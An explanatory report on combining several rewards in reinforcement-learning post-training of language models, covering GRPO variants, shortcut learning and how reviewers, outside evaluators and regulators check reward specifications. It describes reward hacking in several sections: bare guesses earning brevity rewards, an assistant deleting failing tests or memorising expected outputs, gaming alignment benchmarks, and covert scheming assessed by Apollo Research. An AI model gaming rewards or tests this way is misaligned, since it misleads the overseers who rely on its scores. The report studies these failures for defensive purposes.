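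In the mathematics experiment, models were rewarded for correct answers and for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Before this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8 percent on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but 91.5 percent of its answers were too long. Training with GRPO cut that share to 10.8 percent, but accuracy fell to 23.1 percent. Training with GDPO cut it to 6.5 percent and left accuracy almost unchanged at 29.4 percent. In a coding experiment with three rewards, models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but those trained with GDPO wrote fewer overlong answers and fewer programs that crashed or failed to compile.

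GDPO did not stop the model from learning the easier reward first. Under both methods, the length score rose to almost perfect within about 100 training steps, and accuracy dropped during that rise. With a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit.

Rewarding brevity only in correct answers worked better. Under GDPO, the larger model's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. With this reward, lowering the brevity weight from 1 to 0.25 also steadily produced more long answers, as a designer would expect.

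### Correlated terms and unequal scales

The standard deviation that GRPO divides by also depends on how the reward terms vary together. The variance of the total reward is the sum of all the covariances between its terms, including each term's covariance with itself. When terms rise and fall together, the total varies more, so the same difference in total reward produces a smaller advantage. Covariances also grow with the scale of the terms, so one term with a wide range can determine almost all of the standard deviation.

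Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, give an example with four responses and three rewards. The first two rewards are almost perfectly correlated, at 0.98, while the third has a much larger scale and is only weakly related to them. The third reward's own variance makes up 91.1 percent of the sum. Their method replaces the covariances with correlations, which do not depend on scale:

advantage = (total reward − group mean) ÷ √(sum of all pairwise correlations).

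In the example, the denominator falls from about 3.9 to 2.3, so every advantage becomes about 1.7 times as large. Because all the responses in a group share this denominator, CorrGRPO changes how strongly the model learns from a prompt, but not which responses it favours. A term with a wide range still dominates the total. CorrGRPO does keep the weight in the group of failing programs. Only brevity varies there, so the denominator is 1 and the advantages are ±0.05 or ±0.45.

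Hu and colleagues tested the method on coding models with up to 7 billion parameters, using seven reward terms. Four of the terms form a chain, in which a program must have valid syntax to compile, compile to run, and run to pass the tests. The largest model solved 15.8 percent of 228 held-out problems on the first try when trained with GRPO, 16.2 percent with GDPO and 24.1 percent with CorrGRPO. Averaged over four benchmarks, CorrGRPO's gain over GRPO ranged from 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points across the model sizes. However, fewer of the largest model's programs ran without errors under CorrGRPO than under GRPO (80.7 against 85.5 percent).

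Correlated terms may also be a reason not to normalise each term separately. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes four attempts to normalise terms separately for a search agent, using a method that is also called GDPO but is Verma's own. None did better than adding the terms before normalising. Verma's explanation is that good answers, use of evidence and number of searches tended to rise together, so the separately normalised terms conflicted. But one of the four runs crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the runs are weak evidence for this.

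### Terms learned at different speeds

A reward term that the model has already mastered can still disturb training. *SAW* (He, Bi et al., 2026) gives an example in which four responses all score close to the maximum on one term, with small random differences, and one of them has just begun to score on the second term. When GRPO adds the terms, the random differences cancel that response's gain and put another response first. Normalising each term separately can have the same effect, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies the noise. In the paper's second example, this turns random differences of 0.05 into normalised scores of 1.41, almost as large as the real signal.

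The proposed remedy, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), recalculates the weights for every batch. It weights each reward term in proportion to its coefficient of variation, which is the term's standard deviation divided by its mean. For a yes-or-no reward that a share p of responses earn, the coefficient is √((1 − p) ÷ p). If 5 percent of responses are correct and 95 percent are short, the coefficients are about 4.4 for correctness and 0.23 for brevity, so correctness gets 19 times the weight of brevity.

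Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use the remaining room for improvement instead. Their method normalises each term separately, as GDPO does, and then multiplies the designer's weight by

(1 − s)^γ,

where s is the batch's average score as a fraction of the possible range, and γ sets how sharply the weight falls as the model masters the term. With γ = 1, the same batch gives multipliers of 0.95 for correctness and 0.05 for brevity, which is again a ratio of 19 to 1.

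Such a change can make training discourage a response it would otherwise have encouraged. Suppose a response has a normalised score of +1.5 for format and −0.5 for correctness, and the two terms have equal weights. Under GDPO, its advantage before the last step is +1.0. If the average scores are 0.95 for format and 0.4 for correctness, the new calculation gives 0.05 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.225, so training discourages the response. Wang and colleagues derived the value of γ at which the sign changes, about 0.44 in this case.

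The measured gains are modest. SAW raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's tool-calling accuracy from 32.55 to 33.53 percent under GRPO and from 33.82 to 34.02 percent under GDPO. Wang and colleagues improved on GDPO's correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics problems, by up to 5 percent on the 2024 AIME, but trained each configuration only once.

The term a model will learn first is not always obvious. In the tool-calling run examined by He and colleagues, correctness levelled off by about step 30, before most of the improvement in formatting. The difference in scale may have contributed, since the correctness score ranged from −3 to 3 and the format score only from 0 to 1.

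Both methods have limits. If SAW adjusts the weights before GRPO's division, the division still cancels them in any group where only one term varies. Wang and colleagues' multiplier measures how far a score is from its maximum, which may differ from how much the model can still learn. For example, a term that no response can satisfy keeps its full multiplier. Both methods also reduce the weight of an easy term only after the model has made progress on it, which may be too late.

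### When the easier reward takes over

Li and colleagues, whose remainder problem ended in a short wrong answer, studied how training reaches that point. Their mathematical model has a single prompt, a primary reward for correctness and an auxiliary reward for brevity. Each reward is 1 or 0, and the policy chooses among three kinds of response:

- An empty response earns neither reward.
- A shortcut always earns the brevity reward, and is also correct with probability η.
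- A serious attempt earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns nothing for brevity and is correct with probability ρ.

Suppose η is 0.1, ρ is 0.9 and the total reward is the average of the two. The shortcut earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 on average. The serious attempt earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.505. The shortcut scores higher although it is correct only 10 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the serious attempt. In general, its lead is

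(1 − η) × (1 − ρ) × (reward for satisfying one term − reward for satisfying neither).

A rule for combining two rewards is symmetric if swapping them never changes the result. Li and colleagues proved that GRPO drives the probability of the shortcut to 1 under any symmetric rule that gives a higher score for earning one reward than for earning neither, and at least as high a score for earning both as for earning one. This happens even if the policy is initially much more likely to make a serious attempt.

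The proof assumes that both η and ρ are below 1 and that training follows the average update instead of random samples. If either probability equals 1, whichever of the two responses is more common at the start takes over. The result describes where training ends up but not how long it takes to get there. In one simulated case, the shortcut needed a million updates to take over.

In a simulation with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the policy began with 45 percent serious attempts and 5 percent shortcuts. Serious attempts became more common at first, but the shortcut later replaced them, reaching 99 percent after about 10,000 updates.

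Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designers want. If they value brevity as much as correctness, the shortcut is the better response and training has worked as intended. If their true reward is a weighted sum that favours correctness, the shortcut is worse whenever ρ times the correctness weight exceeds the brevity weight. With true weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the shortcut is worth 0.19 and the serious attempt 0.83. The theorem partly shows the risk of using equal weights, which developers may choose for convenience.

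The theorem does not cover methods that normalise each term separately. Li and colleagues simulated one such method, MO-GRPO, which resembles GDPO without its last step. At η = 0.1, the policy still learned the shortcut. With η above about 0.18, where responses could earn both rewards more often, the outcome depended on where the policy started.

They then trained Qwen3 language models on hard mathematics problems, adding one of two auxiliary rewards. The first rewarded answers shorter than 200 tokens. The second rewarded any negative final answer, a deliberate flaw, since only about 5 percent of the correct answers are negative. The table gives the share of held-out problems that each model solved at least once in four tries.

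| Training | Brevity reward, 1.7B model | Brevity reward, 4B model | Negative-answer reward, 1.7B model | Negative-answer reward, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Each term normalised (MO-GRPO) | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Auxiliary reward only if correct | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

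With the plain sum and the brevity reward, both models ended up writing about nine tokens, just enough for a bare guess. With the negative-answer reward, they gave negative answers almost every time.

Two common safeguards did not help against the brevity reward. A weak penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the collapse, and a strong one kept the model from learning much at all. A constraint that at least half the answers be short did not help either. Its multiplier fell to zero within about 20 steps of the model meeting the target, which left correctness as the only reward, but the 4B model still finished at 0.222. This came too late, presumably because the model had stopped writing the longer answers that training could have reinforced. Any method that lowers a reward term's weight only after the model has learned that term could have the same problem.

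### Why a safe weight can stop being safe

With the negative-answer reward, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 were almost harmless for the 4B model but ruined the 1.7B model. A likely reason is that GRPO's division cancels the weight in groups with no correct answer, so 0.1 has the same effect as any other weight. The smaller model probably had more of these groups, since it got 31 percent of its answers right when trained on correctness alone, compared with 50 percent for the larger model. But the two models had similar success rates before training, at 7 and 5 percent, so the difference must have developed as they learned.

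Li and colleagues used their mathematical model to calculate how small the auxiliary weight must be. For the case where no response can earn both rewards, the table shows the largest safe ratio of the auxiliary weight to the correctness weight at different values of ρ, the chance that a serious attempt succeeds.

| ρ | No division by the standard deviation | GRPO, starting with 85% serious attempts | GRPO, starting with 60% shortcuts |
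|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Any below 1 | Any below 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | None found |

Without the division, the safe ratio is ρ. With it, GRPO tolerates a larger auxiliary weight on easy prompts but a much smaller one on hard prompts. In the last case, training favoured the shortcut even when its weight was a thousandth of the correctness weight. A training set usually mixes easy and hard prompts, so one fixed weight has to be safe for all of them.

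The researchers tried five weights between 0.1 and 0.5 for the negative-answer reward on the 1.7B model, and every run ended with almost all answers negative. Smaller weights only delayed this collapse. Developers who test one model for a few hundred steps could therefore approve a weight that fails in a longer run or with another model.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Li and colleagues propose a reward that gives no credit for brevity alone. Writing P for the primary reward and A for the auxiliary one, they train on

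R = P × (1 + λ × A) ÷ (1 + λ),

where λ sets how much the auxiliary reward adds. With λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, a correct long answer scores 0.5, and a correct short answer scores 1. If there are more auxiliary rewards, each adds its own λ × A to the top of the fraction and its own λ to the bottom.

In a group with no correct answer, every score is now zero and the model learns nothing about length. In the two-reward model, this gate provably leads to serious attempts from any starting point, for any positive λ, as long as such attempts sometimes succeed and η is below 1. The 1.7B model's accuracy stayed between 25 and 28 percent as λ varied from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31 percent when only correctness was rewarded.

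With the gate, the 4B model's answers were 44 percent shorter than after training on correctness alone, and 33 percent of them were both correct and short, up from 12 percent. However, the share of problems it solved was about five percentage points lower. The drop was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family, whose accuracy fell from 77 to 63 percent when the researchers rewarded answers of fewer than 128 tokens. A gate stops the model from earning brevity rewards for wrong answers, but it doesn't reduce the number of words needed to solve a hard problem.

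With the gate alone, someone has to choose the primary reward. The full method, Trust-Anchored Gating, automates this choice. The researchers train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward for 300 steps, then use reverse KL divergence to measure how far each copy has moved from the starting model. This is the average, over the copy's own responses, of how much more likely the copy makes each token than the starting model did. The reward whose copy moved least becomes the primary reward, or anchor.

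The idea is that a reward with an easy shortcut pushes the model towards responses it would almost never have written before. On the 4B model, the divergence measured on the trained model's responses was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. The method chose correctness in every setting tested. Measuring on the starting model's responses instead gave 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness. That would have led the method to choose brevity, the wrong reward, because the starting model almost never writes bare guesses.

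Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee that a reward matches the true reward. Training on a reward for agreeing with the user might barely change a model that already flatters people, while training on a sound reward for a new skill might change a model a lot. Developers usually know which reward measures the main task, so the test may be more useful for spotting auxiliary rewards that reviewers should examine.

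The experiments do not establish how often the problem arises in much larger models with carefully designed rewards. The auxiliary rewards were synthetic, and in two of the four settings few or no correct responses could earn them. The main comparisons used models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In the mathematics runs, answers were limited to 512 tokens, so the untrained models probably ran out of space on many problems. A 30-billion-parameter model with a limit of 4,096 tokens lost less accuracy when trained on the plain sum with the brevity reward, falling from 71 to 58 percent, but it still fell to 4 percent with the negative-answer reward.

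The method also assumes one clear main task. The developers of a coding assistant may consider safety as important as correctness, and the gate provides no way to combine two primary rewards. All the rewards depend on the correctness check, so a short program that passes the tests without solving the problem would earn both the correctness reward and the brevity bonus.

### A search agent with five rewards

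Verma's search agent is a less artificial case because each of its rewards addressed a fault seen in earlier runs. The 4-billion-parameter model answered questions by searching a text collection. Its main reward was the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer. A second term rewarded answers supported by the retrieved text, and three penalties covered the number of searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

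Verma added the five terms together and later identified the flaw that "every component pays out independently", so the model could improve its score on the other four terms without getting the answer right. At step 500, it matched the correct answer exactly on 26.8 percent of held-out questions. By step 1,000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9 percent. Training broke down around step 1,302, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. With the limit doubled, the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

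The solution was a gate that opens gradually:

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (the other four terms),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0.5 at F1 = 0 to about 0.73 at F1 = 1. The other terms are multiplied by 0 when F1 is 0, by 0.31 when it is 0.5 and by 0.73 when it is 1. A partly correct answer can therefore still earn something for using evidence, which a strict yes-or-no gate would not allow. The penalties pass through the same gate, however, so a completely wrong answer costs nothing extra however many searches the agent made.

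These results come from one practitioner's runs, and the measurements are uncertain. Two later evaluations of Verma's best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 percent, a gap about as large as the fall that revealed the problem. In a later comparison, a version without the gate performed worse but did not collapse, so rewarding the terms independently may not have been the only cause of the collapse. Training on F1 alone also collapsed, and the agent made many pointless searches, so the extra terms were useful once Verma had tied them to correctness.

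A gate is of little use if the model almost never succeeds, because nearly every response then scores zero and the extra terms have no effect. For such a model, Verma recommends training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems.

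## Where can people check a specification before release?

Developers can fix a reward that favours short wrong answers only if someone notices the fault. They can check for faults at five main review gates before release: the written reward, the training tasks and their graders, samples of behaviour during training, the finished candidate model, and the decision to release it. The table applies each gate to the coding assistant. The last column assumes that nobody outside the company has a veto.

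| Review gate | What reviewers see | Faults that can show | Faults that stay hidden | Main cost | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward | Terms, weights and the rule for combining them | Outcomes in the wrong order, missing properties, terms that overlap | Faulty tests, errors inside a learned safety model | Hours of specialist time | Whoever approves the training run |
| Tasks and graders | Prompts, tests, and the files the assistant can change | Tests that cheating passes or correct code fails | Cheats that nobody thinks of trying | Minutes per task, over thousands of tasks | The team that maintains the tasks |
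| Training samples | Responses and their score on each term | Hacks already in use, one term crowding out another | Rare or later behaviour, flaws that readers cannot see | Reading time, delay to an expensive run | Whoever runs the training |
| Finished candidate | Behaviour on new tasks | Bad behaviour from any cause, including misgeneralisation | The cause, and behaviour the tests do not provoke | Days or weeks of testing | The developer's managers |
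| Release decision | Reports from the earlier gates | Open faults, reports that conflict | Whatever every earlier review missed | A later launch | Senior managers |

### The written reward

Reviewers can test a reward before training starts by scoring imaginary responses by hand. Suppose the coding assistant's reward is

R = 0.6 × correctness + 0.2 × brevity + 0.2 × safety,

with each term between 0 and 1. Two programs pass every test. One is short but does not check its input, and it scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.6 for safety. The other includes the check and scores 0.4 for brevity and 1 for safety. The totals are 0.90 and 0.88, so the reward favours the program with the security flaw. With weights of 0.1 for brevity and 0.3 for safety, the totals become 0.87 and 0.94, and the safer program wins.

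Checking a specification before release takes a specialist a few hours at most. Most of the eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose need little more than the written reward and a description of the task. Reviewers should also ask about the training method, since GRPO can cancel a small weight when no program in a group passes its tests.

A learned term has no formula that people can usefully read, so reviewers can test the safety model by giving it pairs of programs that differ in a single flaw and measuring how far the score falls. Under the revised weights, if deleting an input check raises the brevity score by 0.2, the reward rises by 0.02 points. The safety score then has to fall by about 0.07 to cancel the gain. If it falls by only 0.03, the deletion still increases the reward, even though the weights look sensible.

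### Documents to compare the reward with

Scoring examples helps only if reviewers know which program should score highest. Some developers publish behaviour specifications that describe in ordinary language how a model should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Suppose such a document requires the coding assistant to admit when it cannot make the tests pass, but the reward covers only tests, length and security flaws. An honest admission then earns no more than a false claim of success, and a reviewer can spot the omission by comparing the reward specification with the behaviour specification.

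A behaviour specification usually leaves out how training measures the behaviour. Gilbert and colleagues proposed a document to record this, the Reward Report, in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022). Developers already had datasheets for describing data and model cards for describing trained models. A Reward Report would describe what the system optimises and what kinds of feedback it learns from. Developers would write it in advance, so that regulators and other affected people could discuss the specification too. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposed that developers update the report as the system and its uses change.

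For the coding assistant, the entry on brevity might record that the developers count lines because users complained about padding, that the weight is 0.1, and that they expect programs to shrink by about a fifth. It might also commit them to reconsidering the term if more than 2 percent of programs lack an input check. If programs then shrink by half, a later reviewer can tell that the result was unexpected, which the formula alone would not show because it contains no prediction. But a Reward Report cannot include a side effect that nobody foresaw.

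### Training tasks and their graders

A faulty grader can undo a well-designed reward. Suppose a training task asks for a program that sorts dates, and three tests check the result. Reviewers can check the grader by submitting two programs that should pass, one written in the usual way and one in an unusual way, and two that should fail, one that does nothing and one that only returns the three expected outputs, which it has stored. If the program with stored outputs passes, the correctness term rewards memorising the tests, whatever weight that term has in the reward. This kind of trial would have immediately exposed the grader in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that checked only the last two of twelve digits.

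Reviewers also have to check what the system can change. If a coding assistant can edit the test files, it can delete a failing test instead of fixing the program, and reviewers will not discover this risk by reading the tests.

Reviewers can also find early signs of possible misgeneralisation by checking the training tasks, but not by checking the reward. In CoinRun, the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, which someone could have noticed by looking through the levels. The coding equivalent might be a training set in which the tests always match the user's request. The assistant could then learn to satisfy the tests instead of the user, and nothing in training would correct it.

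If a training set has 10,000 tasks and each takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes 2,500 hours, while checking a random sample of 200 takes 50. If 1 percent of the tasks are faulty, the sample has an 87 percent chance of including at least one. If 0.1 percent are faulty, or ten tasks, the chance is 18 percent. Those ten tasks could still do harm, because GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard problem. Developers can therefore run the do-nothing and stored-output programs against every task automatically, have a language model write more programs that try to cheat, and have people review only the cases that look odd.

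### Samples from training

Once training has started, reviewers can read the model's responses and see each one's score on each reward term. A run of 1,000 steps, with 256 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, produces about two million responses. If reviewers read 50 responses every 100 steps, they see 500, or about one in 4,000. They will learn more from the highest-scoring responses, and from those that score well on one term and badly on another, than from a random sample.

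People checking a specification also need a measure that is not part of the reward. Anyone watching only the training reward of Verma's search agent would have seen progress while its answers got worse.

*Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) proposes building human inspection into robot training. Auditors would divide the robot's behaviour into stretches of time and pass a stretch only if it was both safe and in line with people's preferences. A robot that carried a cup of water to someone and then dropped it would fail. The auditors would then swap the reward for another from a prepared set and let training continue. After a final round of marking, users would receive a sheet showing what fraction of the behaviour had passed on each task.

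Bharadhwaj calls the scheme impractical as described because people cannot watch a robot for hours or days, a changing reward makes learning harder, and the auditors need reasonable replacement rewards. The sheet would also hide how serious a failure was, since a robot that passes 19 stretches out of 20 gets 95 percent whether it was clumsy or dangerous in the other one. Still, a coding assistant's developers could borrow the basic idea by setting points in the run at which training stops unless a reviewer approves the latest samples.

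Stopping or slowing a large run is costly, so a reviewer needs managers' support to do it. Companies sometimes accept the delay. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved.

### The finished candidate

Reviewers of the finished model judge what it does on new tasks, so they can catch both a wrong reward and a misgeneralised goal without knowing what the reward was. For the coding assistant, the most useful tasks would break patterns in the training set, for example by including a test that contradicts the user's request. Reviewers should also test the assistant together with the software that connects it to files and tools. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, has warned that evaluators who test only the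 model may miss this software's effect (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Reviewers can use checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to narrow down the cause of a bad result. Suppose 4 percent of the assistant's programs had a security flaw before reinforcement learning and 12 percent have one afterwards. The brevity weight, the safety model or the tasks could be at fault. If the checkpoints show that flaws became more common just as programs began to get shorter, the reviewers should look at the brevity weight first.

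Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, but good scores can also mislead. Cotra argues that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that testing the final version will not be enough to assess scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. It wants outsiders to assess whole training runs, including the checkpoints, samples, tasks, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. For the coding assistant, these assessors could trace a rise in insecure code to a particular reward term or task.

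### The decision to release

The people who decide on release mostly read other people's reports. They can notice that a known fault has not been fixed or that two reports conflict, but they are unlikely to find a fault that every earlier review missed. The coding assistant's managers might learn that it passes 5 percent more tests than the previous version, but that two testers found its programs careless. The test result is easier to defend in a meeting than the testers' impression. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o although some testers had felt that something was off.

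Developers can reduce this problem by setting release conditions before they see the results. They might decide to hold back the assistant if more than 3 percent of its programs contain a serious flaw, or if an experienced tester objects and nobody can explain the objection. The threshold is still a judgement, but others will notice if someone changes it to fit a launch date.

Outsiders can take part in checks before release only if the developer invites them. Apollo Research says several companies have provided this access voluntarily. The time allowed has varied from none, to less than a week, to more than 20 working days. A week may be enough to run a standard set of tests on a coding assistant, but it leaves little time to design new tests based on how the assistant was trained.

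### Do outside assessors see the reward?

Most outside testing has examined the trained model rather than the reward used to train it. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company reported that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. Developers publish some of the findings in system cards, which accompany new models. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo tested GPT-5.6 for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage for the model's July 2026 system card, and compared it with pre-release checkpoints and other recent OpenAI models. Such a comparison can show that training changed a behaviour, but not which reward term changed it.

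METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers. If a coding assistant reasons that deleting a test is the quickest way to pass, its chain of thought is evidence of a fault in the grader. This access does not reveal the terms and weights of the reward function.

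METR has also examined developers' written safety arguments. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerned Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR had a version of the report with five passages that the public did not see, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes, six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and have access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

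Embedded evaluators' access might extend to rewards. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes a pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that embedded evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. But the assessments that METR published in November examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and did not check reward terms and weights. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, and involved about fifteen interviews and data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

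Redaction limits what everyone except the reviewer can learn. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic says training information may be commercially sensitive, and a reward's terms and weights would probably qualify. METR might therefore be able to report that a reward was faulty but not explain how.

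METR can at least disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The lack of authority matters most once an assessor has found a problem, because six people with good access may well discover a bad reward but cannot make the company retrain the model.

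Qualified assessors and agreed methods are also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that few outside organisations can rigorously assess the most advanced models. Cotra adds that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. An assessor with full access to a coding assistant's reward could check the arithmetic and the graders, but would have no accepted standard for how much weight to give safety.

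### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some testing. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Developers must assess and reduce these models' systemic risks and evaluate the models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers do not need a regulator's approval before release.

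The Act's documentation rules come closer to covering the reward. Annex XI requires a general-purpose model's technical documentation to describe the main design choices in training and what the model is designed to optimise for, and regulators can request this documentation. For the coding assistant, careful documentation would list the three reward terms and explain their weights, much as a Reward Report would, but a developer might try to satisfy the requirement with a sentence about helpful and secure code.

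Separate rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 9 creates a review gate by requiring developers to test these systems before putting them on the market, against measures and thresholds defined in advance. Article 14, on human oversight, requires a design that lets people supervise the system while it is in use, for example by stopping it or overriding its output, as when a recruiter rejects a bad recommendation.

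The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Act's current text gives the dates in force. An ordinary coding assistant would not normally count as high-risk, so the rules for general-purpose models matter more to its developers.

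### What six American companies have promised

In the United States, the main commitments are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

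1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord set no deadlines, but the White House announced some on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs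 will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The first layer covers training, so an auditor could ask to see rewards and graders, but the four layers do not explicitly require this. The auditor's task is closer to verification than to validation. Suppose the coding assistant's developers have a control that raises an alarm whenever the average reward falls. An auditor could confirm that the alarm works while the assistant earns a rising reward for short, insecure programs. To catch that problem, the auditor would have to check whether the reward describes good code.

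## How reliably do human reviewers catch specification errors?

A review's detection rate is the probability that it notices an error that is present. Reviewers who read a model's responses have to come across the error and then recognise it, so even skilled people can have a low detection rate. Suppose a coding assistant writes a password into its program once in every 5,000 responses. Someone who reads 500 random responses will come across at least one such program with probability

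1 − (1 − 1/5,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or about 10 percent. If that reader recognises the fault 60 percent of the time, the detection rate is about 6 percent. Raising it to 95 percent would mean reading about 25,000 responses, which takes more than 800 hours at two minutes each.

Those 25,000 responses would contain about five exposed passwords, and the reader would recognise three of them. If the reader also wrongly flagged 1 percent of the sound responses, someone would have to pick out the three real faults from about 250 false alarms.

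Reviewers can detect faults much more reliably by choosing which responses to read. If the assistant exposes passwords only in programs that connect to a database, and these make up 1 percent of its responses, then one in 50 of these programs has the fault. Reading about 250 of them gives reviewers a 95 percent chance of detecting it, but they have to suspect database programs first.

Developers can also add more gates. If three gates each catch 70 percent of errors and fail independently, 0.3³ = 2.7 percent of errors get past all three. If they all miss the same errors, 30 percent get through. In between, if 20 percent of errors are undetectable to every reviewer and each gate catches 87.5 percent of the rest, each gate still catches 70 percent overall, but the three together miss about 20.2 percent. A fourth gate would hardly lower that figure. Extra reviewers, like extra reward models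 in an ensemble, help only with errors they don't share.

The rates in these examples are invented. Experiments have measured real ones for several kinds of review, and they vary a great deal.

### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tested how well people can judge a written reward. They used a version of the food-and-water grid for which Booth and colleagues' participants had written many faulty rewards. Their own 11 participants had all done reinforcement learning research. Each saw videos of 12 recorded runs of the agent and a ranking of those runs, supposedly from an expert on the task. They then compared two rewards at a time and picked the one they thought better matched the expert's preferences. A choice counted as right if agents trained on that reward spent more time without hunger than agents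 trained on the other.

The participants chose correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. More than half of them did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with the expert, they chose correctly 93 percent of the time, and a chart of the disagreements raised this to 95 percent.

The score, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, compares the expert's ranking with the ranking that the reward implies. If neither ranking has ties, it is

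score = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) ÷ all pairs.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with the self-driving reward that ranks a car crashing on one trip in ten above a parked car. They compare four options, which are arriving, staying parked, crashing, and the one-in-ten gamble. These form six pairs. Most people would disagree with the reward on one pair, because they would rank the gamble below staying parked, and agree on the other five, so the score is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. A reviewer who sees a score below 1 can look for the pair that caused it.

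Six participants spent more time when they had only the rewards and not the score, but still chose worse. Three people, however, made every choice correctly without help.

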